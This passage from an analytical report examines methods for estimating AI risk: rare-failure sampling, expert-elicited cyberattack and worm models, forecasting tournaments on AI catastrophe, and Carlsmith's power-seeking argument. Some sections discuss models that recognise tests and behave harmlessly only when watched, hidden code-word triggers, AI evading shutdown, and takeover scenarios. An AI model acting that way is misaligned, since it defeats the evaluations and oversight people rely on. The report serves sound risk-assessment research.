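All three methods need a reliable way to classify outputs as harmful, and even perfect classification doesn't show whether someone will use a harmful answer to cause real harm. Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. The less safe version still gives many ordinary refusals, and because the original model is at least as likely to give them, each has a weight of about 1 or more. Wrongly flagging a single refusal among 500 samples therefore raises the estimate by at least 0.002, which is 20 times the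 true value in the earlier example. Manually checking the few answers with the largest weights would catch most such errors.

The tail fit has a different weakness, because it assumes that the riskiest queries in a small test resemble the riskiest ones in use. Suppose a model reliably gives a harmful answer whenever a query contains a certain code word, which happens once in 10 million queries. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include the code word, so the ten highest scores will not reflect this failure. The line may miss the most dangerous failure even if it fits those scores perfectly. Importance sampling has the same problem if no test query contains the code word.

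The centre's methods might find the code word by examining the model, but they also require an estimate of how often it comes up. Suppose a failure requires a query with three rare properties. How often real queries have all three depends on what users write, and the model's weights may contain no information about that. Wu and Hilton avoided this difficulty by defining the input distribution themselves.

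Jones and colleagues also assumed that people trying to misuse a model don't learn from their failures. In the worked example, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1.7%. Someone who finds one and sends it 100 times has an over 80% chance of getting a harmful answer, even if the model refuses almost every time. A forecast for ordinary users can't predict how quickly an attacker will find such a query.

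### When the model recognises a test

The estimates also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. That may fail if the model can recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate f when nothing suggests a test, and never when something does. If it recognises a share r of test queries, and mistakes a share s of real queries for tests, then

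measured rate = f(1 − r), real rate = f(1 − s)

With r at 99% and s at 5%, the real rate is 95 times the measured one. Collecting more samples doesn't correct this error. Importance sampling would only estimate the rate under test more precisely, and a tail fit would extrapolate from scores that are all too low.

The centre's 2024 post describes the worst case, a model that pretends to be harmless in training so that it can cause harm later. It argues that such a model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Even if it did so only once in a billion tests, its estimated rate of catastrophe would be far above that of a harmless model, which would hardly ever produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, so an imprecise estimate would be enough to distinguish the two. But the post concedes that a model could wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution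 to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle.

The post presents this as a possibility and gives no example of a model that has done it. The experiments on chatbots don't settle the matter either. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change an elicitation probability 10,000-fold, so test queries could give very misleading results simply because users write differently, even if the model recognised nothing. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing test queries with real ones, and both Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues leave real usage to future work.

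For chatbots, a fairly simple remedy is to build test sets from earlier users' queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest. If developers replay the full text of a real conversation, including the instructions that came before it, the model has no way to tell the test from the original. Developers could then compare elicitation probabilities on the replayed queries with those on an ordinary test set. A large gap would show that the ordinary test is misleading, whatever the reason. This is much harder for agents, because their tests need imitation websites, files and email accounts, and any of these can reveal that it is a test.

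## General-purpose AI: risk models built from scenarios

A failure rate measures how often a language model gives a dangerous answer, but not how much harm follows. That also depends on who uses the answer, what else they have to do, and what the damage costs. Three groups have tried to estimate the whole chain from answer to harm for general-purpose AI, using a method similar to the event tree. They write down scenarios, split them into steps and give each step a number, usually based on expert judgement.

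### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state that steals missile designs. All nine models use the same formula:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

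One of the nine concerns gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies through a web application, copy and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. The researchers took the steps of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do. A gang has to succeed at every step. These are the baseline figures, for a world in which AI gives the gangs no useful help:

| Step | Probability of success |
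| --- | --- |
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| All five | 10.9% |

The full model has other steps too, but the researchers didn't ask experts about any step with a baseline of 85% or more.

Suppose there are 200 such gangs, each makes 50 attempts a year, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000 (the last two figures are made up). The expected loss is 200 × 50 × 0.109 × $500,000, or about $550 million a year. If AI then raised each of the four factors by half, the expected loss would rise about fivefold, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Modest errors in the factors multiply in the same way.

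### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Each scenario is modeled as a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, in which the distribution of each quantity depends on the quantities that point to it. An AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks are at the top, with arrows leading to the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps and the damage, and from there to the annual loss.

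One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The other, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, experts answered a series of questions such as "If an AI can solve every task up to this one, how often will the gang get in?" Anyone who knows a new AI model's scores can then look up the matching estimates without questioning the experts again.

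The matching is rough. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105 and those of the 15 easiest to 120, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest. It had solved two of those, plus three much harder ones.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The estimates for the phishing scenarios therefore extrapolate from skill at coding to skill at deceiving employees. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation.

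### Nine experts, one scenario

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study of the ransomware scenario. In each round, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. Between rounds, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop.

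They agreed least about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some expected many new gangs, but others replied that a lack of technical skill isn't what keeps people out of this business, since groups that rent out ransomware may require a deposit (LockBit asked for one bitcoin). They also disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack more often, because more attacks attract more police attention.

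Getting the victim to pay was one of the most disputed steps. An AI that is excellent at code may be no better at negotiating, and law enforcement has professional negotiators.

A few answers suggest that the task was too hard. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts who take disagreement seriously should also give wider ranges when their best guesses are far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

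A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. In each round, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the annual loss. The mean of the combined results is therefore the arithmetic mean of the nine experts' means. As with the pipe-break panel, this gives high answers a lot of influence, and the mean increase was above the 75th percentile of the results.

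### Experts simulated by a language model

Repeating the Delphi study for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time. For those, Murray and colleagues told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different characters, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were close, differing by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten.

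The simulated experts also disagreed less than people did. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because five characters played by one language model are more like five copies of a program than five separately written versions. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, although the prompt said it could do everything the weaker one could.

### What the nine models found

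With the best AI systems of October 2025, the expected loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated losses would be higher still. There was no clear pattern by type of attacker, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine scenarios.

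The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. But Murray and colleagues identify a statistical artefact as a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, and narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same.

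The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using the results for relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. Comparing two levels of AI ability within one scenario does cancel some errors, but comparing scenarios is riskier because narrowing the ranges affected some scenarios much more than others.

All nine risk models have other omissions. There is almost no public data on failed attacks, because attackers don't report them and victims may not notice them. The models leave out improvements in defences. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which overstates the risk from a well-guarded AI. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left this factor out because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards.

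### A panel on computer worms

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, used a much simpler model to study a single scenario, in which AI helps people write worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked how much damage would follow, considering only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

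Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both used methods of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and someone had leaked that April. Halstead and Righetti call such methods elite exploits, meaning that they work on more than 10 million machines, give the attacker high-level control, and need no mistake by the victim. Amateurs often released worms before 2005, so the authors think many people would do it again if they had elite exploits.

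The model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, pᵢ is the probability that it is able to launch such a worm within a year, multiplied by the probability that at least one member would want to. The expected damage from the first attack is

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage

They estimated this for today's AI and for a hypothetical AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit in three months. By default, they assumed that anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards.

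Eight experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) answered the first survey in mid-2025. Only four of the experts answered the second, about five months later. The experts were people the authors could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts. Unlike SaferAI's panel, the respondents couldn't discuss their answers and then revise them.

The survey also asked for the overall risk directly, as a check on the model. These are the median answers for 2026:

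| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, AI as it was | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with the hypothetical AI | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, AI as it was | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the hypothetical AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The last two rows imply that the new ability would add roughly $20–50 billion a year, while the model put the increase at $1–10 billion. Part of the gap is because the model counts only the first attack, but the authors also think the direct estimates of baseline damage are implausibly high. Two attacks between 2009 and 2025 cost about $11 billion in total, or less than $1 billion a year.

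Respondents disagreed less about the totals than about what contributed to them. They disagreed strongly about whether states would release such worms and what mid-level criminals could do, so two people with the same total could favour quite different precautions. The median respondent thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk, but respondents differed widely on how much.

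Damage estimates are just as uncertain. The WannaCry worm contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours. Simple extrapolations of the damage it would have done without the switch range from $6 billion to $3 trillion. Halstead and Righetti put the rough upper limit for a worm today at about $150 billion, based mainly on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic has since developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti haven't tested whether such a model without safeguards would meet their definition of the ability, but they find it hard to rule out and say the forecasts now look conservative.

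### A workbook for every hazard

SaferAI chose nine scenarios and GovAI chose one. The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, another non-profit, wants developers to look for every scenario. Its framework, set out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, comes with a workbook that assessors fill in.

They start from aspects of the AI system: what it can do, what it knows, and what its surroundings let it do, such as using the internet. For each aspect, they list hazards and trace the pathways by which each could harm people. They also consider what could make the harm spread, such as attackers exploiting the system on purpose. In their methodology paper for SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise how the workbook then turns a pathway into a probability:

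P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

In a made-up entry, the aspect is the ability to write exploits, and the hazard is that a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The pathway runs from a flaw in the hospital's software, through a working exploit and encrypted records, to delayed treatment and deaths. The assessors put the three probabilities at 50%, 10% and 1%, which multiply to 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

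The assessors record likelihoods only in bands that cover orders of magnitude, so this entry might go into the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. They also choose a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table combines the likelihood and severity into one of ten risk levels, and a report card collects the levels for all the hazards assessed.

Bands suit such poor data and let assessors compare very different harms, but they can still be too narrow. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere within a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of 1,000, and the entry could belong in any of three or four neighbouring bands. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

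No completed assessment of a real AI model appears to be public, so outsiders can't compare the workbook's results with actual events. An easier test would be to have two teams assess the same model separately and see how often they choose the same band.

### Average years and terrible years

SaferAI's main result is the expected annual loss, which is the same for a crime that costs $1 billion every year and a disaster that costs $100 billion once a century. Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" for this reason.

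SaferAI publishes a distribution for each scenario, but it shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss and gives little information about how bad a single year could be. Suppose everyone knew that a scenario causes a $100 billion disaster once a century on average. The distribution would shrink to a single point at $1 billion, the average annual loss, and a reader could conclude that losses above $10 billion are impossible, even though each year has a 1% chance of one. The methodology paper says the approach can support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but the published cyber models can so far support only claims about the expected loss.

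The choice of distribution makes this worse. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used the PERT distribution, which has a fixed minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

With a minimum near zero, a most likely value of $100,000 and a maximum of $1 million, the mean is about $230,000. If the maximum is $10 million instead, the mean is about $1.7 million. The researchers chose distributions with limits to exclude impossible values. But for damage, the maximum is what experts know least about, and it can determine the result.

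Murray and colleagues accept most of this. They write that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, that people are bad at allowing for such tails when estimating an average, and that modelling the tail separately would be better.

GovAI also asked about the tail, and the answers show how hard it is to estimate. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without better AI. If we treat damage in that range as $3 trillion, it adds $3 billion a year to the expected damage, a substantial part of the $10–15 billion total. Yet the whole range is far above the $150 billion that the authors consider a rough upper limit for one worm. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other changes the expected damage by $2.7 billion a year.

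### When one AI helps with every step

If a gang uses the same AI model for the whole attack, success at one step makes success at the others more likely. A model good enough to write the first exploit is probably also good at moving through the network, and a gang that gets past the model's safeguards once may get its help with every step. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities therefore underestimates the chance that the attack succeeds.

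How wrong could the product be? If two events have probabilities a and b, and nothing is known about how they are related, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. If two steps each have a probability of 0.1, their joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1, and assuming independence sets it at 0.01.

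With more steps, the upper bound is still the smallest probability. The lower bound is the sum of the probabilities, minus the number of steps, plus one, or zero if that is negative. For the five ransomware steps, the range is therefore 0 to 50%, while multiplying the probabilities gives 10.9%. If the analyst is confident that success at earlier steps never makes the next one less likely, the product becomes the lower bound, and the range is 10.9% to 50%.

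SaferAI has a good reply. It didn't ask the experts for separate probabilities. It asked how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one has, and by the rules of probability

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

holds however closely the steps are related. (With more than two steps, this works if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones.) The estimates also depend on the benchmark scores, which account for some of the link between steps. And because the computer draws all the factors from one expert at a time, an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout.

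The formula is sound, but it requires experts to estimate the success rate at each step among only the attackers who have already got that far. If an expert gives the rate among all attackers instead, the calculation will not reveal the error. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard. Some steps occur several times in one attack, and the experts had to combine all the occurrences in their heads.

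Another problem is that the simulation appears to draw the factors independently once it has chosen an expert and the benchmark scores are fixed. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI triples all four factors and a 50% chance that it changes none of them. Each factor then doubles on average, so independent draws give an average increase of 2⁴, or 16-fold. But the expert believes the factors rise together, so the correct average is (1 + 3⁴)/2, or 41-fold.

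Assuming independence can also make the risk look larger. Where either of two techniques is enough, SaferAI's formula assumes they are independent, so two techniques that each work half the time give a 75% chance of success. If both fail against the same well-defended companies, the chance is only 50%.

The same applies to GovAI's five classes of attacker. If each has a 10% chance of launching a worm in a given year, the formula, which assumes independence, gives a 41% chance of at least one attack. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The history suggests some dependence, since a single leak made both 2017 attacks possible. Halstead and Righetti put the historical rate at about 13% a year by counting two attacks since 2009. Counting those attacks as one event because they share a leak would halve the rate, much as counting Fukushima once changes the record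 for reactors.

They address such problems by keeping the model small, because more parameters mean more chances for correlated errors, and by also asking respondents to estimate the total directly. The direct estimate is useful here because respondents who think the attackers' chances are linked can allow for that.

SaferAI's methodology paper describes two difficulties with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every part, and simple ways of combining the parts often assume independence. Murray and colleagues admit that the first difficulty partly applies to their own method, but believe that confidence intervals and Monte Carlo simulation overcome it. Simulation can't do that alone, because it uses whatever dependence between steps the analyst specifies, and the analyst has to specify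 this even without knowing how the steps are related.

### Reporting a range

Probability bounds analysis avoids this choice. Analysts state only what they know about each input and calculate the lowest and highest results consistent with that knowledge. The approach combines interval arithmetic with probability theory.

Suppose an attack has two steps. The first succeeds between 5% and 20% of the time and the second between 10% and 30%, and the analyst knows only that success at one never makes success at the other less likely. The lowest probability that both steps succeed is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The highest is 20%, the smaller of the two upper limits. With 1,000 attempts a year, there will be between 5 and 200 successful attacks a year on average.

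An input that varies, such as damage, gets a pair of curves called a probability box. For each amount, the curves give the lowest and highest probability that the damage will be no greater. Suppose the analyst knows only three points: half of the attacks cost up to $100,000, 95% cost up to $1 million, and none costs more than $10 million. To find the lowest possible mean, put every attack at the bottom of its range:

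0.5 × $0 + 0.45 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $1 million = $95,000

To find the highest, put every attack at the top:

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.45 × $1 million + 0.05 × $10 million = $1 million

Multiplying by the number of attacks gives an expected loss of between about $0.5 million and $200 million a year.

That range spans a factor of about 400, but a decision-maker can still use it. If the limit for acceptable losses were $1 billion a year, the losses from this scenario alone would be below it, however the steps are related. Recalculating the range under different assumptions also shows what to study next. If the steps turned out to be independent, the upper figure would fall from $200 million to $60 million. If the worst attack could cost $100 million instead of $10 million, the upper figure would rise to $1.1 billion and exceed the limit.

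Data can narrow the bounds. For the two classifiers in the customer-database example, which miss 10% and 8% of harmful commands, the Fréchet bounds on the probability that both miss the same harmful command are 0 and 8%. The test of 1,000 commands described earlier gave an estimate of about 4%. Researchers could test AI-assisted attacks similarly by giving teams the same AI model and recording which steps each team completes. Murray and colleagues would prefer such experiments to expert opinion where feasible, but point out that the experiments are expensive and can't cover future AI models or top-level state attackers.

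### Scenarios left off the list

Bounds on the listed scenarios don't cover the omitted ones, which the total counts as zero risk. SaferAI chose its nine scenarios partly because they were common in the past, and removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking power stations. But an AI that gives amateurs expert skills could make those attacks realistic.

The formula works poorly for unprecedented attacks, even those someone has thought of. If no hobbyist has ever attacked a power station, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise this and say that such cases need absolute estimates instead of multiples, and that kinds of attack nobody has imagined need a different approach.

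The scenario definitions leave out some risks. In all nine of SaferAI's scenarios, a person or a state decides to attack, so the models have no term for an AI agent that breaks into a system without being asked. GovAI left out worms that can rewrite their own code as they spread, though this ability is arguably what AI would add to the worms of 2017.

The workbook's systematic search should leave fewer gaps. But a team that looks harder will list more hazards, so its model may appear more dangerous on a report card than a model that a careless team assessed. Total scores are therefore comparable only if the teams covered the same list of hazards.

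### What the EU asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, companies must develop scenarios, model them with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or a verbal rating such as "moderate". The bounds in the previous example would qualify, as would a cell in the workbook's table.

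Companies must also define in advance how much risk they will accept, and include a safety margin for the limits of their assessment. The Code doesn't prescribe how to calculate that margin. If a company multiplied the probabilities of the five ransomware steps without knowing how the steps were related, the margin would have to cover the gap between 11% and 50%, plus any allowance for scenarios missing from the list.

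## AI catastrophe: probabilities from forecasters

The cyberattack models could start from a baseline of crimes that happen every year, but no AI system has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so estimates of that risk have no such baseline. The available probabilities come from asking people, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has made some of the most thorough attempts to collect them.

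### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

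The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of experts or superforecasters, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally saw another team's arguments. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for good written reasoning.

Paying forecasters for accuracy works for a question that resolves in two years, but not for one about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) argues for reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The tournament used it for all dates after 2030. If the whole group is wrong, however, the best score goes to whoever predicts the group's mistake.

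A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
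| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on that measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that group had only five people. Superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting one another and were no better than the experts at predicting the experts, so they may just have known their own small community well.

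The tournament's experts weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped each side would learn from the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others.

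*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were.

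The tournament's format may be partly to blame for its results. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament also ended just before the release of ChatGPT, but when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their old forecasts.

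A later study gave people more time and had them discuss only AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Half were chosen because they were worried about AI and half because they were sceptical. The worried group put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. By the end, the two groups largely understood each other's arguments but had barely changed their estimates.

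The researchers then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. On average, learning the answer to the best question would reduce the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they thought there was only a 1% chance of that finding.

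Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. That question also covered disasters short of extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with 25% and 0.1%. Still, the sceptics seem to have been more doubtful that the danger was near than that it existed.

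### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

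| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models probably caused all four events. Counting them as one event favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in each row would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the events were independent.

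The experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So the experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological change, which happened to be right about AI.

Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so it gives no good reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%.

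Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicted no catastrophe would likewise be right every year until the first one occurred.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth survey, held in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe again, with the same threshold of 10% of people dying within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

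| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who held both views in the last row and expected progress between the two scenarios would put the overall risk by 2100 between 2% and 10%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12%. Different people answered, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

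A single figure would require the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out that the panel's survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. An answer of 30% for rapid progress could mean a 30% chance that every panellist will choose it, or near certainty that progress will be ambiguous and 30% of panellists will choose it. The institute corrected the wording of the panel's first report, which had seemed to give the probability of each scenario.

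The ninth survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both gave a one in four chance that the disaster, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 16–18% chance by 2031, so this forecast can be tested fairly soon.

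Superforecasters no longer consistently predict slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (spring 2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

### Percentages and odds

Estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI.

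In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000, while the experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed by a factor of eight.

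The new form in the experiment made small answers easier to write, but the examples may also have pulled people towards numbers in the millions. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same examples as percentages. Neither median seems to be a reliable estimate of the risk, because people with a settled view wouldn't change it 600,000-fold when the form changes.

The experiment didn't include experts or superforecasters. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the superforecasters' answer fell by a factor of 84 (the cube root of 600,000), it would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 22,000.

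### Carlsmith's six premises

Another approach is to split the catastrophe into steps that are easier to judge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
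| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
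| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers who used the same premises reached different probabilities. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value (e.g. from 65% to 75%, or from 40% to 46%) is enough to double the product, and few people could say which set of numbers is right.

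The probabilities must also take account of what the earlier premises imply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control:

| | Hard to control | Easy to control | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise 3 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Premise 4 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Premise 5 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 44% | 0.4% | 22% |

The averages for premises 3, 4 and 5 match Carlsmith's figures, but multiplying them gives 10%, less than half the correct 22%. If premise 3 is true, the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 50% to 87.5%, so the probability of premise 4 should be 84% instead of 65%. If premises 3 and 4 are both true, the probability of premise 5 should be 66%. With these corrections, the product for all six premises would be 11%.

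Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so his 65% and 40% may already include this adjustment. If they don't, the product is probably too low, as with the steps of a cyberattack.

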